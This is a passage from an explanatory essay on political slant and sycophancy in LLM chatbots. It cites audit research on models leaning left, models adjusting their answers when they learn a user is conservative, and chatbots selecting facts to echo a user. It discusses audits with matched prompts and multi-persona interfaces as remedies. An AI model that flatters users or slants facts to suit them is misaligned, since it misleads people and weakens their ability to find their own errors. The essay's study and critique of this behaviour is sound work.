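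The slant appears to be real, but it is hard to measure. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026) cites a study that placed 25 of 26 models in the left-libertarian quarter of the Political Compass, a questionnaire about economic and social views. It also notes that models' answers to such questionnaires depend more on the wording of the prompt than on the model. Ghosh and colleagues say that most larger models lean slightly left on average, but that a single model can lean right on immigration and left on reproductive rights.

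Removing sycophancy could make a model's liberal slant more noticeable to some users. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* describes work by Törnberg and Schimmel in which models showed less liberal bias when they had information that the user was conservative. A model trained to give everyone the same answer would no longer make that adjustment, so its answers to conservative users would be more liberal than they are now unless the developer also corrected the underlying slant.

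A chatbot can also push back harder on one side than the other, and a developer who measures only polarization may not notice. For example, a chatbot that argues harder against supporters of the Main Street closure than against opponents can narrow the gap between the two groups' views as much as an even-handed chatbot does.

A chatbot that echoes its user by selecting facts to suit her is also influencing her, and it protects her independence poorly because she is less likely to discover that she is wrong. The better answer to the objection is to make the assistant's influence depend on evidence and let outsiders check that it does. They could send a model the same message from a supporter and an opponent of a policy, then compare how often it objects, how strong the objections are and whether the facts are right. This would reveal sycophancy if the model agreed with both, or a slant if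 it was tougher on one side than the evidence justifies.

Ghosh and colleagues also propose changing the interface. Instead of a single answer, users would see several personas side by side, each giving a different perspective. This would make it harder to mistake one model's view for the only reasonable one, and users would weigh the perspectives themselves. But someone still has to choose the personas, and if one of four presented a fringe claim about vaccines, giving them equal space could make it look as if a quarter of experts agreed with it. Ghosh and colleagues acknowledge that researchers have mostly evaluated such systems with automated scores or expert ratings rather than with their intended users.

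How strongly an assistant should challenge a user also depends on the kind of question. If a user believes that an election was stolen, the assistant can say that investigators found no evidence of it, even if this changes her politics. The question about Main Street is partly one of values. An assistant can report what happened to accidents and shop sales in other towns, and mention the delivery vans, without telling her whether a quiet street matters more than a parking space.
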